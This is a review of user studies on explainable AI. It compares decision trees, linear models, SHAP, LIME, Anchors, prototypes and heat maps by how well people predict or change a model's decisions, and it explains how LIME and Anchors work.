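*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko et al., 2022) tested whether people understand interpretable models better than black boxes in two areas of public policy. One set of models predicted which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail their final year, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other predicted which of 21,613 houses around Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide where to inspect.

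The researchers recruited 168 people who worked in school education for the first study, and 168 from the property business for the second. Each participant worked with one interpretable model and one black box, in random order. There were four possibilities:

- A decision tree, shown as a diagram.
- A linear regression, shown as a formula with a cut-off.
- A random forest with SHAP diagrams.
- The same random forest with no further information.

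The two black boxes were therefore the same model presented in two ways. For every model, participants also saw a description of its purpose, inputs and outputs, along with a ranking of its features by overall importance.

Participants did two tasks with each model. In forward simulation, they saw a student or a house and predicted the model's decision. They then saw another case along with the model's decision and chose the feature most important to the model overall. Finally, they rated how well they understood the model and how confusing they found it. In each study, the comparison covers 160 observations for the interpretable models and 160 for the black boxes.

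Neither study found a significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes in forward simulation, but results varied between individual models. In the school study, people did best with the plain black box, although its lead over the tree was not significant. In the housing study, they did best with the black box that had SHAP diagrams. They did significantly worse with the linear regression and the plain black box than with the tree. The overall housing result therefore combines one model that people predicted well and one they predicted badly in both the interpretable and black-box groups.

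The difference between the two groups in choosing the most important feature was not significant either. But the answers for individual models varied widely, especially for houses:

| Model | School: most common answer | Housing: most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | First-year grade, 65 of 83 | Living area, 30 of 76 |
| Linear regression | First-year grade, 72 of 77 | House grade, 71 of 84 |
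| Black box | First-year grade, 60 of 69 | House grade, 45 of 72 |
| Black box with SHAP | First-year grade, 87 of 91 | House grade, 75 of 88 |

People did worst with the tree in both studies. For the housing tree, 30 people chose living area, 24 chose the size of the house above ground and 20 chose the house grade, so at most 30 of the 76 were right. Bell and colleagues found that people often picked the feature at the top of the tree (the root) or one near the bottom, even though the ranking showed them which was most important.

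A feature's position in a tree is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose a bank approves only applicants with both low debt and a guarantor, and half of all applicants meet each condition, independently of the other. The chance of approval is 25% at the start, 50% after a "yes" on debt and 100% after a "yes" on the guarantor. Someone following the tree might credit debt with 25 points and the guarantor with 50. If the tree checked for the guarantor first, these figures would swap, but every decision would stay the same. SHAP gives each feature 37.5 points. Lundberg and colleagues used conditions of this kind to criticise an older method that followed only the tree's own order.

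The wording of the task probably caused some mistakes too. Participants saw one student or house but had to name the most important feature for the whole model. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some answered about the individual case instead.

People rated the interpretable models as significantly more confusing in both studies, and in the housing study they also felt they understood these models less. In the school study, 41 of the 77 people who saw the linear regression found it confusing, compared with 14 of the 69 who saw the plain black box. Confused participants were worse at forward simulation, except with the plain black box. Bell and colleagues suggested that extra information had overloaded these participants. But people who struggle with a formula for other reasons will also call it confusing, so the ratings do not show what caused the mistakes.

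The accuracy results partly support Rudin. In both studies, the best black box and the best interpretable model differed by about one percentage point in overall accuracy. Bell and colleagues also checked the quarter of cases that each model ranked highest, because a school or tax office can act on only a limited number. Among the top-ranked houses, 85% of XGBoost's choices were above the price limit, compared with 78% for the decision tree. However, participants never saw XGBoost. They saw a random forest, which matched the decision tree's 78% and, in the school study, tied with the linear regression at 70%. This weakens Bell and colleagues' suggestion that black boxes may be both the most accurate and the most explainable models.

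### Why people did better with trees when they calculated by hand

In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, people clearly did better with trees than with a neural network. One reason this result differs from Bell's is that Slack's participants had to calculate the network's output on a worksheet, while Bell's participants saw none of the random forest's calculations and so could not make errors in them.

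Participants in Bell and colleagues' study could also use what they already knew. A teacher can guess that a student with poor first-year grades will fail, and the ranking confirmed that the model relied on those grades. The inputs in Slack's study had no meaning, so participants could not guess this way. Bell and colleagues had no group that saw only the details of the student or house, so it is unclear how many correct answers came from prior knowledge.

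The plain black box comes closest to such a group, because people saw only the ranking. In the school study, people did no better with the tree, the formula or the SHAP diagrams than with the black box. In the housing study, they did better with the tree or the SHAP diagrams. The extra information may have been more useful there because it is harder to guess which houses a model will place above a particular price.

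Meaningful inputs do not always remove the advantage of a readable model. The apartments in the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues were just as familiar, yet people still predicted the two-feature model's output better when they could see its numbers. Those experiments measured forward simulation more precisely than Bell's study, because each person predicted ten ordinary prices and the researchers recorded how far off each guess was. Bell's participants answered one question per model, which was marked right or wrong.

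A non-significant result also does not show that two kinds of model are equally explainable. With 160 right-or-wrong answers on each side, chance can easily shift the difference by about ten percentage points either way. A gap as large as the 17 points between Slack's tree and network would probably have shown up, but a five-point gap could easily have gone unnoticed. To show that the models are equally explainable, researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then show that the true difference is smaller. If they chose five points, they would need several times as many answers as Bell and colleagues collected.

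## Rules compared with weights as explanations of the same neural network

Slack's and Bell's participants worked with different models, so the decision logic and the form in which people read it changed together. In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), all participants had to predict the decisions of the same neural network. Only the surrogate model they saw differed, which was a decision tree (rules), a linear model (weights) or a mixture of the two.

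### One network, two surrogates

The researchers trained one network to classify wines as high or low quality and another to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Each network used six attributes, such as a wine's alcohol and sulphates or a mushroom's height and width. Participants saw the classes only as "Type 1" and "Type 2", so they could not rely on what they knew about wine or mushrooms.

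The weights appeared as a fixed factor next to each attribute. A positive total meant Type 2 and a negative total meant Type 1. The rules appeared as a flowchart with a cut-off at each step. Both explanations were global, meaning they were the same for every case. The researchers hid the surrogate's own answer during the test. Some people saw a small version (two levels of questions or three weights) and others saw a larger one (three levels or six weights), but size made no significant difference.

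The 340 participants each did 40 forward simulation trials and then 40 counterfactual ones. They could see the explanation on some trials but not on others. In the forward trials, they learned the network's decision after each answer. In the counterfactual trials, they had to reverse the network's decision by making the smallest possible change to exactly one attribute, and they never learned whether they had succeeded.

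The researchers chose cases so that the network's decisions were split evenly between the two types and each surrogate agreed with the network 90% of the time. In forward simulation, guessing would therefore give a score of about 50%, and following the surrogate perfectly would give 90%.

Another 300 people failed a comprehension screen on the interface and both kinds of explanation, so almost half of those who tried did not take part. The screen may have excluded people who could read a flowchart but not a weighted sum, so the results could make the harder format look easier than it is for the general public.

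### Predictions with the explanation in view and from memory

| Data and explanation | Forward accuracy in view | Forward accuracy from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, rules | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Mushrooms, weights | 65.6% | no significant difference |
| Wine, rules | 74.8% | 63.9% |
| Wine, weights | no significant difference | 72.3% |

When people could see the explanation, they predicted the mushroom network's answers much better from rules than from weights. If their mistakes were spread evenly over the cases, they gave the tree's answer about 86% of the time and the linear model's answer about 70% of the time. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest two reasons: the mushroom tree had two fewer end points than the wine tree, and the mushroom data had more relationships that a weighted sum cannot capture. With only two datasets, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

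Hiding the rules lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points for mushrooms and 11 for wine, while hiding the weights made no significant difference. For wine, people did better when remembering weights than when remembering rules. The group that saw a mixture also did about equally well whether or not they could see an explanation.

These scores from memory do not show how much people learned from the explanations, because participants could also learn from the feedback. For example, someone could notice that strong wines are usually Type 2 and use that pattern without an explanation. Every group saw an explanation at some point, so there is no baseline for calculating a simulatability gain.

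*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), a companion experiment by the same researchers with 335 people, did include a baseline group that saw no explanations. It compared this group with people who saw feature attributions or a simpler version without negative scores. When the explanations were hidden, people who had trained with either version generally predicted the AI's decisions better than the baseline group. So people can retain some of what they learn from an explanation after it is removed, although this experiment tested local attributions, not trees or fixed weights.

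### How people used each explanation

The researchers first asked 24 students to think aloud while doing both tasks, to find out how people reason with rules and weights. The table applies the strategies they found to the woman with an income of 30 and a debt of 10. The rules come from the loan tree, and the weights come from the formula 0.2 × income − 0.9 × debt + 2.5, which imitates the loan network for some applicants.

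| Task | Strategy | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Adding up | weights | 6 − 9 + 2.5 = −0.5, so the network refuses her |
| Forward | Judging by the largest factors | weights | Debt counts heavily against her and hers is high, so it refuses her |
| Forward | Following branches | rules | Her debt is over 8 and her income is not over 40, so it refuses her |
| Counterfactual | Working backwards from the total | weights | She is 0.5 short, and 0.5 ÷ 0.9 is about 0.6, so lower her debt to 9.4 |
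| Counterfactual | Adjusting a large factor by feel | weights | Lower her debt until it seems low enough |
| Counterfactual | Crossing a threshold | rules | Lower her debt to 8 |
| Counterfactual | Repeating a recent change | either | Lower her debt by 3, because that was the last change |

Students who added up usually rounded the numbers and skipped small terms. This worked until the total was close to zero, when one student found the sums too complicated to settle the answer. Working backwards took even more arithmetic. One student who needed to lower a total by 290 divided this by 90, the factor for the mushroom's height, and decided to reduce the height by a little over 3. None of the students could work backwards sensibly when the weights were hidden.

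Students who judged by the largest factors ignored the exact numbers and remembered only which attributes mattered and in which direction. In the main experiment, the tutorial on weights suggested a similar shortcut, so participants there did not come up with it entirely on their own.

People may find fixed weights easier to remember than attributions, which change with every case. In the *CoAX* experiment, Bin Rawshan and colleagues estimated each person's strategy from their answers. When people could see the attributions, they all appeared to add them up, except those whose answers were best described as random. Only 32% to 65% still did so when the attributions were hidden, depending on the dataset, and the rest relied on the same few attributes in every case.

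### A model of how people choose a strategy

Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model called CoXAM to simulate people who use rules or weights. It combines a model of memory, a model of how people reach a decision from uncertain evidence, and a method for choosing between strategies.

In CoXAM, each weight is a separate memory. Its strength is the logarithm of a sum in which each past use adds 1/√t, where t is the number of seconds since that use. If someone has read a weight only once, 100 seconds ago, its strength is ln(0.1) = −2.3. If they also used it 16 and 4 seconds ago, its strength is ln(0.1 + 0.25 + 0.5) = −0.16. CoXAM then adds random noise and subtracts a penalty if the memory does not match what the person is trying to recall. If the result is below a threshold, the person cannot remember the weight.

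People have to remember more to use a tree than to use weights. To follow three levels, a person has to recall an attribute, a cut-off and the next branch at each level, or nine items. If they recall each item 95% of the time, they will recall all nine only 63% of the time. Someone who forgets one weight can still judge by the others. CoXAM also represents judging by the largest factors as a set of rough impressions, which start from the sign of each weight, improve with feedback and depend less on remembering exact numbers.

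The simulated person then uses the evidence to make a decision. For weights, the strength of the evidence is the absolute value of the summed contributions divided by the sum of their absolute values. Contributions of 6 and −9 give 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2, while −6 and −9 give 15 ÷ 15 = 1. With weaker evidence, the simulated person takes longer and makes more mistakes.

CoXAM then compares strategies by their value:

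value = chance of success − c × time in seconds

Here c is the amount of accuracy a person would give up to save a second. The researchers estimated it separately for each participant. A small neural network, trained beforehand on four other datasets, selects the strategy and how much effort to put into it.

Suppose someone has learned both explanations of the wine network. The accuracies and times below are CoXAM's averages when an explanation is visible. The last two columns give the value, in percentage points, for a patient person and a hurried one.

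| Strategy | Accuracy | Time | Value if c is 0.5 points | Value if c is 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following branches | 72.1% | 8.7 s | 67.8 | 54.7 |
| Judging by the largest factors | 75.5% | 11.2 s | 69.9 | 53.1 |
| Adding up | 48.6% | 11.4 s | 42.9 | 25.8 |

The patient person should judge by the largest factors, and the hurried one should follow the branches. Judging by the largest factors is 3.4 points more accurate but takes 2.5 seconds longer, so it is the better choice for anyone who values a second at less than about 1.4 points of accuracy. From memory, people average 65.5% in 8.3 seconds when following the branches and 73.5% in 11.0 seconds when judging by the largest factors. This raises the threshold to about 3 points per second, so even the hurried person should judge by the largest factors.

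In simulations of the group that saw both explanations, CoXAM mostly followed branches for both wine and mushrooms. Bin Rawshan and colleagues concluded that people prefer rules because they are quicker to use. But nobody observed these choices directly, and the speed advantage of rules depends partly on the model's assumptions that reading an item takes one second and a mental calculation takes two.

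In the condition where people saw only weights, CoXAM mostly relied on the largest factors for wine and added up the factors for mushrooms. Adding up was right 62.7% of the time for mushrooms but only 48.1% for wine, no better than guessing. The researchers think this is because the wine data had larger numbers, which made mental arithmetic harder.

On forward trials, CoXAM's average accuracy was typically within about 2 percentage points of people's, and the two had a correlation of 0.91 across 12 conditions. On counterfactual trials, the typical error was 5.5 points and the correlation was 0.72. The researchers had fitted CoXAM to each participant's answers, so these results are weaker evidence than correct predictions about new people would be. For the mushroom task with rules, a much simpler model did better on a measure that penalises extra adjustable numbers. That model assumes people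 follow the tree but sometimes answer at random.

### Changing the network's decision

People found it harder to reverse the network's decision than to predict it. For wine, they reversed it 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. For mushrooms, success rates did not differ significantly between the formats.

CoXAM suggests that the wine tree's cut-offs were in the wrong places. Simulated people who saw the explanation and crossed a threshold reversed the tree's decision 61.3% of the time but the network's only 33.2% of the time. Those who instead adjusted a large factor by feel reversed the surrogate's decision, here a linear model's, less often (55.8%) but the network's more often (50.3%).

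In the loan example, for instance, the tree and the network both refuse an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 12. The tree would approve him if his income rose to 41, because that is over 40. But at that income the network's score is 0.2 × 5 − 0.3 × 7 + 1 = −0.1, so the network would still refuse him until his income reached 41.5.

A surrogate can agree with a network on 90% of cases and still have this fault, because most cases may be far from the point where the decision changes. The smallest change that reverses the surrogate's decision always ends close to that point, where a small error matters most. Larger changes succeeded more often in the simulations, but participants were told to change as little as possible, and those who saw rules made smaller changes. Participants also received no feedback, so they couldn't learn to make larger changes.

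CoXAM also attributed about 43% of the counterfactual trials with rules to repeating a recent change. This strategy was quick but had the lowest success rate, 20.9% for wine when the explanation was in view.

### Why earlier comparisons disagreed

Earlier studies had given conflicting answers about whether rules or weights help people more. Slack's participants did better with trees than with weighted sums. In some other experiments, people predicted a model's behavior better with rules from a method called Anchors, and in others they did better with weights from LIME. Bin Rawshan and colleagues concluded that the better format depends on the task and the data.

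Slack's participants could always see the tree. In the newer experiment, rules also had a clear advantage for mushrooms when participants could see the explanation. The counterfactual tasks differed too, because Slack's participants judged a change the researchers had made, while those in the newer experiment had to find one themselves. Slack's tree made the decisions itself, so its cut-offs were exact, whereas the wine tree only imitated a network. These differences may explain why people did well with a tree on Slack's "what if" questions but poorly at reversing the wine network's decisions.

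The shape of the data explains less of the disagreement, since most of Slack's datasets suited weighted sums. The arithmetic on Slack's worksheets may explain more, because people in the newer experiment could skip the exact sums and judge by the largest factors.

Some comparisons found little difference between formats because they measured something else. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gave 286 people common-sense questions, such as which season suits a hiker who likes cool weather but has allergies when flowers bloom. A virtual assistant suggested an answer to each question, and its suggestions were wrong for five of the 14 main questions. One group saw no explanation, and each of the other seven saw a different kind, such as decision trees or feature importance scores.

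Participants then rated the explanations on 30 statements, for a possible total of 30 to 210. Trees averaged 164 and feature importance 167, compared with 158 for no explanation. Counterfactual explanations scored highest, at 177, and were the only kind that people rated significantly above no explanation. The groups did not differ significantly in how many questions they answered correctly.

This does not contradict the results on rules and weights. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so there was no model for people to predict, and the correct answers were facts about everyday life. With about 36 people per group, the experiment could also have been too small to detect modest differences. People who saw trees said they agreed more with the assistant's wrong suggestions than people who saw feature importance, but they did not follow them significantly more often. Silva and colleagues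 treated the difference in reported agreement as tentative because they measured it with a single question after each scenario.

A more recent experiment on loans also found no clearly best type of explanation. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to approve or reject eight applications each. Different groups saw rules, feature attributions, similar past cases, counterfactuals or the AI's prediction alone, and one group had no AI help. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Cau and Spano scored answers against the real outcome rather than the AI's decision, so this experiment did not test forward simulation either.

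People can also rate two explanations as about equally understandable but do worse on a test after seeing one of them. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) described decision trees for heart disease risk to 49 people in ordinary sentences. Sometimes people saw only the rule that applied to one patient, and sometimes all the rules for high risk. For the smaller trees, the average understandability ratings were almost equal, at 0.71 for one rule and 0.72 for all of them, on a scale from 0 to 1. But when asked to select the features that mattered to the model, people were wrong about 7% of the features after seeing one rule and 19% after seeing all of them. For the larger trees, these error rates were 13% and 30%.

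Part of that gap may come from the scoring. After seeing all the rules, people had to select every feature in the tree, so anyone who chose only those that applied to the patient lost marks.

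## Explanations added to text, tabular and time-series classifiers

The wine tree was a surrogate for a whole network, so it had to account for every wine with a few cut-offs. LIME and Anchors explain one decision at a time, so their explanations only need to be accurate for cases similar to the one being explained. Both run altered versions of that case through the model and use only the outputs, so they work with any type of classifier.

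### How LIME explains one decision

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, described how it explains the classification of a text:

1. Make many altered copies of the text by deleting random words.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the probability it gives.
3. Give each copy a closeness score, which is higher if the copy is more like the original.
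4. Fit a linear model that predicts the probabilities from the words present. It may use only a few words, and close copies count for more.

The weights of this linear model are the explanation. Suppose a network gives the review "This movie is not bad" a 0.9 probability of being positive. For simplicity, suppose also that LIME can delete only "not" and "bad", and that each deletion halves the closeness score.

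| Words kept | Network's probability | Closeness | LIME's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| "not" only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| "bad" only | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| neither | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

The estimates come from the formula 0.2 + 0.5 × "not" + 0.1 × "bad", where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. LIME chooses the linear model g that minimises

sum over copies z of [ closeness(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² ] + complexity(g)

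Here f is the model being explained, and closeness(z) = exp(−distance² / width²), where the user sets the width. For text, the complexity term limits g to K words by being zero if g uses at most K and infinite if it uses more. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with a faster approximate method and then fits their weights. In the example, the sum is 1 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.4² = 0.09, and no other formula of this form has a smaller sum.

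With LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a decision by a random forest of 1,000 trees in less than three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. They also tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words per decision, so they knew which words it should find. On average, LIME found more than 90% of them.

LIME can expose a bad model. One classifier sorted newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was right only 57% of the time on ordinary websites about the two subjects. People with no expertise in machine learning improved the classifier by reading LIME's explanations and marking words to remove.

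### How LIME's settings affect the explanation

If all four copies in the example counted equally, the best formula would be 0.375 + 0.35 × "not" − 0.05 × "bad". The word "bad" would then count slightly against the review instead of slightly for it, although the network is the same. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, found that changing only the width could flip signs in this way for a model trained on wine data. They advised using a large width and thought LIME's default was satisfactory.

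For tables of numbers, LIME by default divides each input into four ranges and reports the effect of being in a range, such as "debt between 8.5 and 11". Garreau and von Luxburg proved that two cases in the same ranges get the same explanation, apart from random variation. The loan network refuses an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 but approves one with the same income and a debt of 9. If both debts are in the same range, LIME gives both applicants the same weights. An applicant just outside that range may get very different weights.

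How well LIME works also depends on the type of model. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for a linear model, LIME's weights are proportional to the model's own and unused inputs get a weight of zero, again apart from random variation. They found distortions that could mislead people when LIME explains models that divide the inputs into regions, such as decision trees.

*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that small changes in LIME's random sampling can produce a different explanation for the same patient. It also notes that LIME's weights, unlike SHAP values, do not add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, so it is hard to check whether the explanation leaves anything out.

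### Anchors

LIME doesn't show which other texts its weights apply to. Someone who sees that "not" has a weight of +0.5 in "This movie is not bad" may expect "This movie is not good" to be positive too. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaces the weights with a rule. For "This movie is not bad", the rule is that the model will almost certainly classify any review containing both "not" and "bad" as positive.

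The method judges a rule by two measures:

- Precision: among altered copies that satisfy the rule, the share that get the same decision as the original.
- Coverage: the share of all altered copies that satisfy the rule.

An anchor is a rule that applies to the original case and has at least a chosen precision, here 95%. The program starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each step. It estimates precision by sampling and takes more samples when two candidates are hard to tell apart. Among the rules that very probably reach 95%, it returns the one with the widest coverage.

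An anchor is therefore a sufficient reason that allows some exceptions. Under the rule "low debt, and either a high income or a guarantor", low debt alone led to approval in 75% of completions, so it is not an anchor at the 95% threshold. Low debt and a high income together would qualify. The 95% applies only to the altered copies, which may not resemble real cases.

Anchors can become very long when a case is close to the point where the decision changes. In one example, a model gave a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and his anchor had nine conditions, including his race, age range and occupation. Few other people satisfy all nine, so the rule does little to help predict the model's decisions about other people.

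Ribeiro and colleagues compared Anchors with LIME in a study of 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students predicted a model's decisions on new cases but could say "I don't know". On the income data, after seeing one explanation, students with anchors made predictions for 43% of the cases, all of them correct. Students with LIME made predictions for 89%, of which 68% were correct. Anchors also took less than half as long to use.

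Letting people skip questions favours narrow explanations. If the students had tossed a coin for each question they skipped, they would have scored about 72% with anchors and 66% with LIME, compared with 100% and 68% on the questions they answered. After two explanations on the same data, precision was 87% with anchors and 90% with LIME. On data about former prisoners, it was 96% with anchors and 73% with LIME.

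### Keeping explanations from giving the answer away

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a stricter test. They trained two neural networks. One judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, and the other judged from a census record whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They were right about 81% and 83% of the time. Students then tried to predict their decisions with one of five kinds of explanation:

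- LIME, with five weights.
- Anchors.
- Decision boundary: a similar input that gets the opposite decision, with the steps that lead to it.
- Prototype: the most similar known case, with scores for the parts of the input that made it similar. This method replaces the original network with one that classifies by similarity.
- Composite: a combination of the other four.

A LIME explanation includes an estimate of the model's output, so anyone who sees it with the case can read the decision from it. For this reason, Hase and Bansal's forward simulation test never showed explanations for the cases people had to predict. Students studied 16 examples with the network's decisions, then predicted its decisions on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. The difference between the two scores is the simulatability gain.

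In the counterfactual simulation test, students saw an input, the network's decision on it and an altered version of the input, then predicted the network's decision on the altered version. They did this first without explanations and then with explanations of the original decision. The alteration changed the network's decision in half of the cases.

The networks were right on half of the test cases, so a student who always gave the true answer would score only 50%. Students also had to answer every question.

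### Which explanations helped

The study collected 2,166 answers from 32 students. The table shows the gains in percentage points. The first two columns group the answers by data type, and the last two group the same answers by task.

| Explanation | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchors | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
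| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |
| Average score before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |

Only the two gains in bold were statistically significant. LIME helped people predict decisions about census records, and prototypes helped them predict how changing an input would affect the model's decision. No method clearly helped with text.

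Even these two results are uncertain. The gain for LIME was probably between 2 and 20 points, and the gain for prototypes between 1 and 18. The table has 20 gains, so about one would look significant by chance even if no explanation had any effect. Each combination of data and method also had only about four test sessions. In the forward test, people saw the explanations during a second look at the examples, and no group got a second look without explanations. Practice could therefore account for part of any gain, although three of the five methods had slightly negative forward results.

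LIME may have worked better on census records because every record has the same few columns. Someone who learns that being married raises the prediction can apply this to the next person, whereas a weight for "bittersweet" is useful only if the word comes up again. Students also said they struggled to remember what they had learned from the examples.

For one film review, anchors and LIME both explained why the network classified the text as positive but didn't identify what could make it negative. The review read "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". When "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", the network classified it as negative. Only seven of the 13 students given explanations predicted this. The anchor was the word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied once that word was replaced. LIME listed all three replaced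 words but gave each a weight below 0.04, too small to suggest that the decision would change.

### Why ratings did not identify the useful explanations

Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?"

| Explanation | Text | Tabular |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Anchors | 3.9 | 5.0 |
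| Decision boundary | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Prototype | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Composite | 4.5 | 5.1 |

On tabular data, students rated LIME highest, and it had the largest gain. They rated the composite second, but its gain was close to zero. They rated prototypes last, although prototypes gave the only clear improvement in counterfactual simulation across the two datasets.

The ratings also didn't reliably predict whether a student would get an individual answer right. In the counterfactual test, each student rated an explanation and then used it to make a prediction. On text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for tabular data was almost the same. Ratings and accuracy may be weakly related, but people who chose explanations by rating could easily have chosen ones that didn't help.

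### More practice, and language models as participants

The students in Hase and Bansal's study could not try out their own inputs. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let 173 people do this with classifiers that separated genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants guessed the model's decision, then edited the review to make the model less confident in that decision. The model's output and the explanation updated as they typed. After every two practice reviews, participants did the same tasks on a new review without explanations.

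No explanation significantly improved forward simulation. For BERT, a language-processing network, people predicted 57.1% of outputs correctly without explanations and 56.4% with LIME. For a linear model, people who saw its weights predicted 54.5% correctly, compared with 53.1% for those who did not. A linear model with a separate weight for every word is too large for people to learn from 20 reviews, even though each weight is easy to read.

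Differences were clearer when people edited reviews to reverse BERT's decision. They succeeded on 12% of the test reviews without explanations and on 8% with LIME, which was not a significant difference. Another group, which had practised with a linear surrogate built to imitate BERT across all reviews, reversed 32% of the decisions. This group was shown the surrogate's weights as highlighting, along with the 20 words that counted most towards each class. The surrogate matched BERT on only about 88% of reviews, so an explanation can be useful without being fully faithful.

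*Evaluating Explainable AI* and *Explain, Edit, and Understand* tested explanations of single decisions, and the format of such explanations may matter. According to *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), earlier experiments had conflicting results on whether counterfactual explanations with a single alternative value improve people's understanding of a model. In that paper's own research, participants understood the model better with counterfactuals that gave a range of values than with no explanation.

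Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants because experiments with people are expensive. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using text classifiers and three kinds of explanation, including LIME. The explanations slightly improved how well three of the four language models predicted the classifier's decisions, and did not help the fourth. The language models often just classified the text themselves. On several datasets they predicted more than 70% of the classifier's decisions without seeing any examples or explanations, partly because they made some of the same mistakes as the classifier.

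Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0" prevents this shortcut but creates another, because an explanation can give the answer away by revealing which class a label stands for. Poché and colleagues tested a fake explanation that only revealed that Class 0 meant "surgeon", and it scored higher than all the real explanations in its category.

### How accurate a heat map has to be

In these experiments, nobody knew exactly how faithful each explanation was. Baer and colleagues controlled faithfulness in an experiment with 200 people and simulated curves. Each curve was a random line of 200 points, with a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) added over 30 of them. The random line had bumps of similar size, so people needed the heat map to know which one determined the class.

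The correct heat map highlighted those 30 points. For the less accurate maps, the researchers shifted the highlighted area sideways until it overlapped the correct area by 85%, 70% or 55%. The maps otherwise looked alike. Participants saw them during both practice and the test, but the maps did not reveal the answer because they marked a place without showing whether it held a peak or a valley.

| Overlap | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
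|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 |

Guessing would give .5. The standard deviation measures how much people's scores varied.

The researchers used an ordinary significance test and a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a fall in accuracy of a size chosen in advance. They chose .10, or two more mistakes in 20 questions. If both tests are negative, the result is inconclusive.

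| Comparison | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | −.066 | −.148 to .017 | inconclusive |
| 100% to 70% | −.146 | −.222 to −.070 | accuracy fell |
| 100% to 55% | −.165 | −.240 to −.090 | accuracy fell |
| 85% to 70% | −.081 | −.142 to −.019 | accuracy fell |
| 70% to 55% | −.019 | −.070 to .032 | no fall as large as .10 |

The interval for the step from 100% to 85% includes both zero and −.10, so a small error in the heat map may do no harm or may reduce people's correct answers by more than two in 20. The step from 70% to 55% also shows no significant fall, but its whole interval is above −.10, so the researchers could rule out a fall that large.

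Baer and colleagues think there is a threshold between 100% and 70% map accuracy, below which further errors make little difference. The individual scores support this. One cluster of people did very well with fully correct maps, but nobody scored above .75 at 70% or 55%. Less accurate maps reduced the number of people who worked out the task, rather than lowering everyone's score by a similar amount.

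However, a steady decline could produce much the same averages. Accuracy fell by .066 and then .081 in the first two steps, which left it only .044 above chance, with little room to fall further. A test with more levels between 100% and 70% could show whether accuracy drops suddenly.

### Predicting, naming the rule and feeling sure

Of the 23 people who got at least 16 of 20 answers right with fully correct maps, only 12 could name the rule. But 12 of the 14 people who named the rule scored that high.

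The link was weaker with the 85% maps, where 17 people named the rule but only eight of them reached 16 correct answers. A slightly shifted map may let people find the right idea but make it harder to apply to each curve. Some may also have mentioned "peaks" only in passing, which was enough for the researchers to count their answer as correct. Only four people named the rule with the 70% maps, and two with the 55% maps.

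Across all groups, 23 people described only the heat map, for example by saying that the AI focused on the hot areas. They may not have realised they had to look at the shape of the curve under the colour.

Participants also rated five statements, such as whether they understood how the AI worked. Among people shown fully correct maps, those who gave higher ratings tended to predict better, with correlations between .28 and .43. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. Ratings therefore tracked accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, which users normally cannot check. The difference between the groups is tentative, because with about 50 people, chance alone can produce a correlation of up to about .28.

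### What the simulated AI made possible

Baer and colleagues assigned each curve's class when they created it, rather than training a model to classify it, and told participants that an AI had made the decision. This let them set the accuracy of the heat maps exactly. With a trained network, they would have had to estimate what its decisions were based on, and its mistakes could have affected the results.

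The experiment's results are hard to apply to real explanations. Its errors were always a sideways shift of one highlighted block, whereas a method such as LIME may make errors throughout the input or miss one important part entirely. The simulated AI also used a single simple feature and was never wrong.

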